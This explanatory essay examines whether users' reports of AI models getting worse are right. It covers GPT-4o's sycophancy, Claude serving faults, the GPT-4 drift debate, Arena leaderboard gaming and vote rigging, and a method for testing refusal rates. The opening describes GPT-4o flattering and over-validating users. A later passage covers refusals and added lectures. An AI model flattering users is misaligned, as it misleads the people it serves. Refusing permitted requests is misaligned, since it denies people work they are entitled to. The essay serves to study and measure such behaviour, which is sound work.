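Accounts differ on how much the testers had noticed. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the testers had a specific diagnosis that OpenAI could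 have checked. Its competitor Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test then counted the same kind of ratings. If people tend to rate flattery highly, this training makes the model more flattering and the test shows an improvement. A good result was therefore likely whether the update made the model more useful or only more pleasing, so it was weak evidence for either.

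Users also disagreed with one another. Those in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back daily, while those who complained in public were, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it, OpenAI's most vocal users. In March, before this update, the company's leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Someone who enjoys flattery has little reason to complain about it, so complaints alone would have missed the most affected users.

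The late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the "last couple of" updates had this problem, but OpenAI wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. People may notice a sudden increase in flattery more easily than a level they are used to.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to announce even subtle updates. Willison (2025), a programmer who runs his own informal test on every model, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If they had felt uneasy about most of the updates,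 their unease about this one was a weak warning.

### Three faults in Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. The reports continued, and in late August the company opened an investigation. It found three separate faults in the systems that run the models and described them the following month in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

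| Fault | Dates | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| An error corrupted the choice of tokens | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious mistakes in code, in Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| A shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes dropped the best one | Late August; fixes on 4 and 12 September | Confirmed in Haiku 3.5, suspected in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

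The first fault grew on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests to the wrong kind of server. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misdirected. Some were affected much more, because the server that handled a request usually handled the follow-ups too.

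This helps explain how users could notice a fault that the company's tests missed. Suppose Claude completes 80% of requests correctly on the right server and 50% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 79.76%. A tester sampling all the traffic would need more than 400,000 answers before the fault and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A user whose requests all go to the wrong server sees a drop from 80% to 50%, and would need only about 40 answers before and 40 after for the same chance. Another user, whose requests all go to the right server, sees no change, so the two would give different accounts of their own sessions and both be correct.

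A fault could also disrupt Claude's work without lowering its final evaluation score much, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The third fault came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

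User reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms, at different rates, on different platforms. Together the reports looked like random deterioration, and nobody could have worked out from them that there were three causes. They became more useful once Anthropic knew what to look for. After fixing the third fault in Haiku 3.5, its engineers noticed that some complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same fault, and they reversed the change that caused it there too.

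In its report, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't fully check this. A user who blamed busy servers at the end of August would have been partly right, because a change in how Anthropic handled its traffic had made the problems worse, but wrong to infer a deliberate policy.

Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on the systems that serve real users, and build better tools for investigating complaints.

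### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, users were complaining again, this time about Claude Code. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the software around the models. The models had not changed, and developers whose programs called them directly through the API saw none of these faults.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much faster. Users agreed that quality was lower, but disagreed with Anthropic about whether the time saved was worth it. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

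The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting Claude's reasoning at every turn, so Claude worked without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive, which was roughly correct. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

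On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic then removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

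Anthropic's staff use Claude Code themselves, but they did not reproduce the problems at first either, because many of them used a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. The company has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version, test every system prompt change more widely, and release risky changes gradually.

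One user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the actions a model takes through other programs (InfoQ, 2026). She found that Claude was reasoning less and had moved from researching code before changing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's report describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm everything she claimed. The logs came from ordinary work, so the tasks varied, and some of the shift could have come from that. Even so, her figures gave Anthropic something more definite to compare with its own records than a complaint that Claude had got worse.

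After reading Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". He had taken a different view of similar complaints about GPT-4.

### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

In the months before July 2023, many enthusiasts became convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse, and some believed that OpenAI had weakened it to save money. OpenAI denied it. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing flaws that had always been there, now that the novelty had worn off.

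*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. It reported that the June version was much worse at deciding whether a number was prime and at producing code that ran. Many readers treated this as proof of what they had been saying.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the first version of the study were prime. When they tested 500 numbers that were not prime, the March model nearly always called them prime and the June model nearly always said they were not. The model's usual guess had changed, which looked like a loss of ability because the original test included only primes.

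A later version of the study added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that called every number prime would score only 50% on this test, so the March model must have used a better method, but checking the last digit would have been enough. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5, so a model that called those composite and all other numbers prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30 to prevent such shortcuts.

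The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 took the shortcut, but the study's examples are consistent with that. The March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175, but wrongly wrote that 4323 is not divisible by 3. The June version had also stopped following the instruction to work step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June.

The result for code depended on the scoring rule. Chen and colleagues asked for code only and sent each answer straight to an automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. A company whose software ran GPT-4's output directly would have found its product broken, while a programmer reading the same output in a chat window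 might have found it better.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour but did not show a loss of capability, meaning what the model can do with the right prompt. They added that this is little comfort to users who have spent weeks finding prompts that work and must now start again. Users had good reason to believe that something had changed, but much weaker grounds for saying that GPT-4 had become less capable, and the study gave no evidence that OpenAI had weakened it on purpose. James Zou, one of the study's authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was improving or declining.

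Chen and colleagues gave an opinion survey to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and found that 27% of the answers changed. They also ran each version twice to measure how much the answers varied by chance. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's did, so chance could not account for the whole difference.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that every claim about such changes needs a check of this kind, and that a finding of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed. Without that figure, a company's finding of "no change" doesn't contradict its users. An average can also hide a change. Kaplan trained small models on harmful advice and found that some of their behaviour shifted clearly, but an overall score would have missed the shift.

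### How a complaint leads to a cause

The number of complaints is a poor guide to how many people a fault affects. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If one in 100,000 posted a complaint in an ordinary week, the company would see 5,000 complaints without any new fault. A company can learn more from a sudden rise, but a rise may also come from a news story or a popular post.

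Users are no better placed to identify causes, because a transcript doesn't show which server produced it or what the hidden instructions were. Without that information, people readily guess, as some did when they suggested that ChatGPT was winding down for December. Specific examples are much more useful than guesses about causes. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic credited the users who sent feedback through the program or posted examples that others could reproduce.

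Sometimes a few reports are enough to identify a problem. Willison (2026) records that in July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI found that this happened mostly when users had given the model full access to their computer without protections. The model would try to make a temporary folder by changing a setting that points to the user's home folder, and then delete the home folder by mistake. A deleted folder was clearly a problem without a statistical test, and the reports had enough details in common for engineers to find the pattern.

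After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to look for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The researcher had noticed a real change from a few examples, but could not have known its size. OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time, and a few months later staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

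### When nobody finds a large fault

Users were at least partly right in most of these cases, but companies have more reason to publish an investigation that found something than one that didn't. People also remember the complaints that led to a public apology. So the published cases can't show how often a wave of complaints means that something is wrong.

An investigation at OpenAI ended less clearly. Complaints about Codex, its programming tool, increased around the launch of a new model on 15 September 2025. The team saw no sign of a problem in its own use or in its main product measurements, but assigned some of its best engineers to look for one. The team switched all OpenAI staff to the setup that customers used, sorted through more than 100 reports a day, and tested every version of Codex from the previous months that might be at fault. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*,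 reports that the team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

The team did find several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell when a conversation grew so long that the program had to summarise the earlier parts and continue from the summary, which was happening in a growing share of sessions. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex, which did better with simpler setups in the team's tests. Some people may therefore have seen worse results partly because they were using Codex in more demanding ways.

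Complaints about speed were similar. Average response times had improved, but in a few sessions the model was retrying tasks and waiting longer each time, so the users in those sessions were right that their jobs took longer.

A failure to find a large fault doesn't prove that none existed. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes a fault that the engineers missed, although it first shipped on 1 October, before the investigation began. By his own account, he reported it on 8 January 2026 with its cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements of its effect, and OpenAI then fixed it. The fault arrived about two weeks after the complaints started, so it can't explain the earliest ones.

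## How users test models informally, and how to make it repeatable

Few users send a company measurements like johnzfitch's. Most judge a model by trying it on their own work. Itzhak and colleagues asked 51 volunteers about this habit, and 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. The most common methods were giving it a task from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well an answer fitted their way of working.

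Of the volunteers, 86% had also come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. This is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it sounds, because the question was whether it had ever happened. Someone who has tried dozens of models has probably had at least one such surprise, whether the benchmark or their own impression was wrong. The volunteers had responded to posts on sites such as X and Reddit, and 92% used AI every day, so the survey mainly describes enthusiasts.

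The researchers collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and technology news. They used two AI models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to find passages in which someone tried a model on a specific task and judged the answer. They then checked these passages by hand. Because they had searched for words such as "feels" and "vibes", the collection can show the range of things people test but not how common each one is.

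They sorted what they found into seven choices about the input and eleven about the output. The input choices include the kind of task, how strict its constraints are, and how much the tester deliberately leaves vague. The output choices include correctness, clarity, how tiring an answer is to read, whether the model resists the user's wishes, and how human it seems. Two testers who disagree about a model can use the list to check whether they gave it different tasks or judged the same answer by different criteria.

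### The same answers, judged for a beginner and an expert

Itzhak and colleagues also automated a vibe test for programming. An AI model turns a short description of a user, such as a student with little Python experience who wants clear explanations, into a profile of what that user asks for and values. It then rewrites standard programming problems as that user might phrase them. Two models answer each problem, and AI judges pick the better answer from the user's point of view. If only one answer's code works, that answer wins. Otherwise, the judges compare qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by how much the user cares about each.

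The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model also from OpenAI, on a sample of 100 problems.

| Simulated user | Original prompt | Reworded, nothing personal added | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

All four users had the same original prompts, so the range from 1% to 91% comes from which user the judges were judging for. Correctness hardly mattered, because a model wins automatically if only its code works, and GPT-5.1 won 1% of comparisons for the intermediate learner, so it can rarely have been the only model to solve a problem. When the researchers read the answers, they found that GPT-5.1 often gave a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long explanations like a tutor's. The judges preferred the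 explanations when judging for a beginner and the short solutions when judging for an expert.

Rewriting the prompts for the beginner raised GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% to 77%. Rewording them without personal detail raised it only to 6%, so new wording alone doesn't explain the gain. The win rate probably rose because GPT-5.1 can explain its code well but does so only when the prompt calls for it. Testing with bare benchmark prompts, or with prompts copied from an expert, wouldn't show a beginner this. The effect doesn't appear for every pair of models. When a larger Qwen3 model was compared with a smaller one, the larger won 54% of the beginner's comparisons with either kind of prompt.

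No real beginner took part, so the 77% is an estimate based on AI judgments of what a beginner would prefer. The researchers wrote the four user descriptions, GPT-5.1 wrote the personalised prompts, and the two models being compared were also two of the three judges. The results were mostly similar when a Qwen model rewrote the prompts instead. Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons, and on the original prompts they agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time. But the researchers had selected comparisons with fairly short answers on which at least two AI judges agreed. Only eight of the 32 used personalised prompts, and agreement on those was too low to support a conclusion.

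### Scoring a model's manner

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the models' answers instead of a user's profile. GPT-4o reads pairs of answers to the same prompts and proposes differences between the two models, such as how friendly they are. Two cheaper AI judges then give each pair a score of 1 if model A is friendlier, −1 if model B is, and 0 if there is no difference. The average of these scores, called separability, measures how consistent the difference is. If A is friendlier in 60 of 100 pairs and B in 20, the separability is (60 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.4. The system drops differences that are too small or that the judges can't agree on, then looks for new ones in the pairs whose answers it still can't tell apart.

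VibeCheck applied this to public votes comparing Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was about as popular as the other two, although it did worse on traditional benchmarks. VibeCheck found that Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics, all of which voters tended to like. Using ten such traits, a simple statistical model was 80% accurate at identifying which model had written an answer, but only 61% accurate at predicting which answer the voter preferred, compared with about 50% for guessing. A ready-made list of ten common traits predicted votes just as well, though it was worse at identifying the models.

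Experienced users who say they can recognise a model by its manner are therefore probably right, but manner is a poor guide to which answer a person will choose. Votes also vary unpredictably, so the highest possible prediction score is unknown. VibeCheck predicted preferences much better for mathematics (73%) and image captions (89%), but in those tests AI judges, not people, supplied the preferences.

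VibeCheck can also miss what matters most to a user. In an earlier study, 200 people compared answers by ChatGPT with answers by humans and listed the differences. VibeCheck found most of these differences, but it missed that ChatGPT may invent facts.

Programmers care about more than whether code runs, and some of their other standards are easy to check automatically. For *SWE-IF* (first titled *Vibe Checker*), Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 instructions that a program can verify, such as keeping every line under a certain length or limiting the number of branches in a function. They added five instructions to each of about 2,200 programming problems and tested 31 models. When the models received all five at once, the best followed every one on 47% of the practical problems and 41% of the contest problems.

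The researchers then compared these scores with the models' ratings from more than 800,000 public votes on coding answers. A combined score for working code and instruction following matched the ratings better than either score alone. The best combination could not have done worse, because they tried every possible weighting, including 100% of each, and reported the best. They say the margin was clear, but they chose the weights using the same models on which they measured the match. For practical problems, the best weight for instruction following was 40% by one measure of correlation and 70% by another, so the right weighting is uncertain.

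On practical problems, how well a model followed instructions predicted its ratings better than whether its code worked, but the reverse was true on contest problems. This fits the survey volunteers' complaint that benchmarks miss how well an answer fits their work, at least for everyday programming. The result doesn't show that checking instructions works better than VibeCheck, because matching the average ratings of whole models is much easier than predicting one person's vote.

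### What public votes record

The votes in both studies came from Arena, a public site that used to be Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The prompts and standards are as personal as in any vibe test, but the site hides the models' names and counts the votes. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from paired contests. If two models have ratings *a* and *b*, then

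*chance that the first beats the second = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a) ÷ 400))*

*Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the ratings for 12–18 October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 points, Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1,507, and the thirtieth model had 1,476. If ties are ignored, the formula implies that voters would prefer the leader to the second model 53% of the time and to the thirtieth 57%. A user who spends an evening with the first and thirtieth models could easily prefer the thirtieth.

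When models are closely ranked, a few votes can decide their order. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers found that removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top of the leaderboard. In both votes, the leader had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so losing two at random would almost never have this effect. The study, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), reports similar fragility in rankings for vision, web design and search. Readers can avoid most of the problem by treating near ties as ties. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

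Companies can also gain by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several versions privately and release only the best, and that Meta tested 27 before launching Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If a company entered 27 identical models with that margin and kept the highest score, luck would add about 20 points on average, more than the gap between first and second place in October 2026.

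Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that resembles Arena, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and LMArena disputed their claims. But The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, and that the version without this tuning did significantly worse.

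People can also cheat by rigging votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank on a leaderboard with about 1.7 million votes. Only about 1% of contests involve any given model, but a model's rank also depends on its rivals' ratings, so a cheater can help it by voting in contests between other models.

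In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated other ways of cheating, using about 100,000 real votes for 55 models. A cheater could add copies of a model that their favourite usually beats but its rivals don't, or always write prompts in a language their favourite handles well. Combining the methods could lift a model by up to 45 places. The simulations with the largest gains assumed the cheater could add thousands of votes, but gains of two or three places needed less than 2% of the total.

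Honest votes also depend on who casts them. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes that Arena's public data contain nothing about the voters except the language of their prompts, and finds that preferences differ between languages. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recorded who their participants were. They collected conversations from 23,404 people in the US and UK and found that a model's rank could shift substantially between age groups. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits people for studies, so they have an interest in showing that samples matter.

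People who vote on model answers can judge only what they can see. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) points out that preference votes reward answers that seem helpful but only weakly check whether they are correct, honest or safe. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

### Turning "it refuses more" into a test

A vote records an overall preference, but many hunches are narrower. For example, someone who uses a model at work may suspect that the new version refuses more often. They can test this themselves if the old version is still available.

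Before testing, users should write their claim down as a prediction, such as "On requests like the ones I make at work, the old version will refuse 10% and the new one 20%."

The test is fairer if the user picks requests at random from their history before the update. Using only requests that the new version refused would bias the test. Suppose the two versions are identical and each refuses any request 10% of the time. If the user takes ten requests that the new version refused and tries them on the old version, the old version will answer about nine, and the new version will look far stricter.

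The requests should also be varied. Repeating 10 requests 20 times each gives 200 answers, but a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. If the correlation between answers to the same request is 0.5, those 200 answers estimate the overall refusal rate about as precisely as one answer to each of 19 different requests. The test should also include a separate group of requests that a model ought to refuse, because a version that refuses less often may also have become less safe.

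Both versions should get each request in a new conversation, with the same settings and over the same days. The user should run the test through the product they had doubts about, because a test through the API would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. The company may withdraw the old version, so the user should run the requests and save the answers before an update arrives.

A colleague or a short script can then remove the version names, shuffle the answers and keep the key. The grader might still recognise a version by its style, as VibeCheck's results suggest. The grader can check for this by guessing which version wrote each answer. If the guesses are much better than chance, someone who doesn't know the models should do the grading.

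The grader also needs a definition of a refusal. One workable rule is to count an answer as a refusal if it doesn't attempt the main request and gives safety or policy as the reason. Answers that only partly do the task, ask a question or report a technical error go in separate columns. The user can try the rule on about 30 spare answers and then keep it fixed, because changing it during grading would make it easy to get the expected result.

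Two people should grade some of the same answers independently. Simple agreement is misleading when refusals are rare. Two graders who each called 10% of answers refusals at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

*kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

If the graders agree on 90% of the answers, kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. They still disagree about many of the refusals, so the rule probably needs to be clearer.

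### How many answers are enough

Most people's impressions rest on too few chats to show how common a behaviour is. A behaviour that occurs in 5% of chats has only a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten chats (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If many users each had ten chats, most would never see it, and some would see it twice and think it was common.

Ten chats without a refusal don't prove much either. A model that refuses 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing that result (0.74¹⁰), so it is compatible with any true refusal rate up to about 26%.

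Comparing two versions takes many more answers. If their true refusal rates are *p* and *q*, the number needed from each version is roughly

*n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²*

The factor of 7.85 sets the test's chance of detecting a real difference at 80% and its chance of a false alarm at 5%. For rates of 10% and 20%, *n* is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200.

| Old version's rate | New version's rate | Answers needed from each |
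|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | about 30 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |

With only 20 answers from each version, a doubling of the refusal rate from 10% to 20% would be easy to miss. The old version would have a one in four chance of refusing at least as many requests as the new one.

Suppose the user collects 200 answers from each version and finds 20 refusals from the old one and 40 from the new one. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 17. The new version very probably refuses more often, but the user can't yet say it refuses twice as often.

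Because both versions received the same requests, the user can also look at just the requests that only one version refused. If the new version refused 30 of these and the old version refused the other 10, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance in about two of every thousand tests.

Grading 400 answers at 30 seconds each takes a little over three hours. An AI judge would be faster, but its mistakes can shrink the measured difference. If it mistakes 5% of ordinary answers for refusals and misses 10% of real refusals, true refusal rates of 10% and 20% will be measured as 13.5% and 22%. The user should check a sample of its grades by hand.

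After each update, the user can run the same requests again, keeping them private so that they stay out of training data. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one in 12 updates, so the user should check a surprising result with new requests. Running an unchanged version twice, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, also shows how much the count varies without an update.

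### What the count misses

If both versions refuse 10% of the requests, the user may still have noticed a real change that the test didn't measure, and "refuses more" may have been their best description of it. The new version may do what they ask but add a lecture, or leave out the part they needed. It may also become less compliant only after an hour of conversation, which single requests in new chats can't show.

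The user can then restore the version names, read 30 random answers from each version and note any differences. For example, the new version might answer questions about medicines but leave out the doses. That difference can become the next claim to test, with its own definition, prediction and set of new requests.

AI tools can help with reading transcripts. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, is useful for behaviour that develops over several turns. The user describes a situation in plain language, and an AI auditor acts it out in conversation with the model. An AI judge then scores the transcripts so the user can read the most interesting ones first. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets users search transcripts they already have for behaviour that fits a description, such as "the model did only part of the task", and look for patterns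 in the results.

An auditor trying to provoke reluctance will find more of it than people meet in ordinary use, so the share of its conversations with refusals is a poor estimate of the everyday rate. The auditor may also cue the reluctance, as Hans's questioners cued his answers. The user can check for this by reading what the auditor wrote before the model became reluctant. If a pattern still looks real, the user can look for its cause by changing one part of the prompt at a time, as CHIVE does, and then measure how often the pattern occurs in a new random sample of ordinary requests.
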